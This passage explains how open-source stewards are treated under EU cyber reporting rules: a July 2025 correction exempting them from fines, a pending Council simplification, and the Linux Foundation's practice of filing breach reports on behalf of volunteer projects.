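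An official correction in July 2025 exempted stewards completely from fines. In the first published text, the exemption didn't cover the paragraph on reporting breaches, so a foundation could apparently have been fined for a late report. More changes may follow, because the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying cyber reporting rules. That position isn't yet law, so companies still have to meet the present deadlines.

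Volunteers can't reasonably carry duties designed for companies, and the exemption from fines doesn't give them more time. The Linux Foundation's solution is to have its own legal entities act as stewards and file the reports. When a project learns of an attack, it only has to tell its steward at once. LF Energy tells maintainers to do this while they fix the problem, "never instead of fixing it". One office that knows the forms and has someone on call can serve many projects. Someone would have to offer that service within days to a tool that has just become popular and belongs to no foundation.
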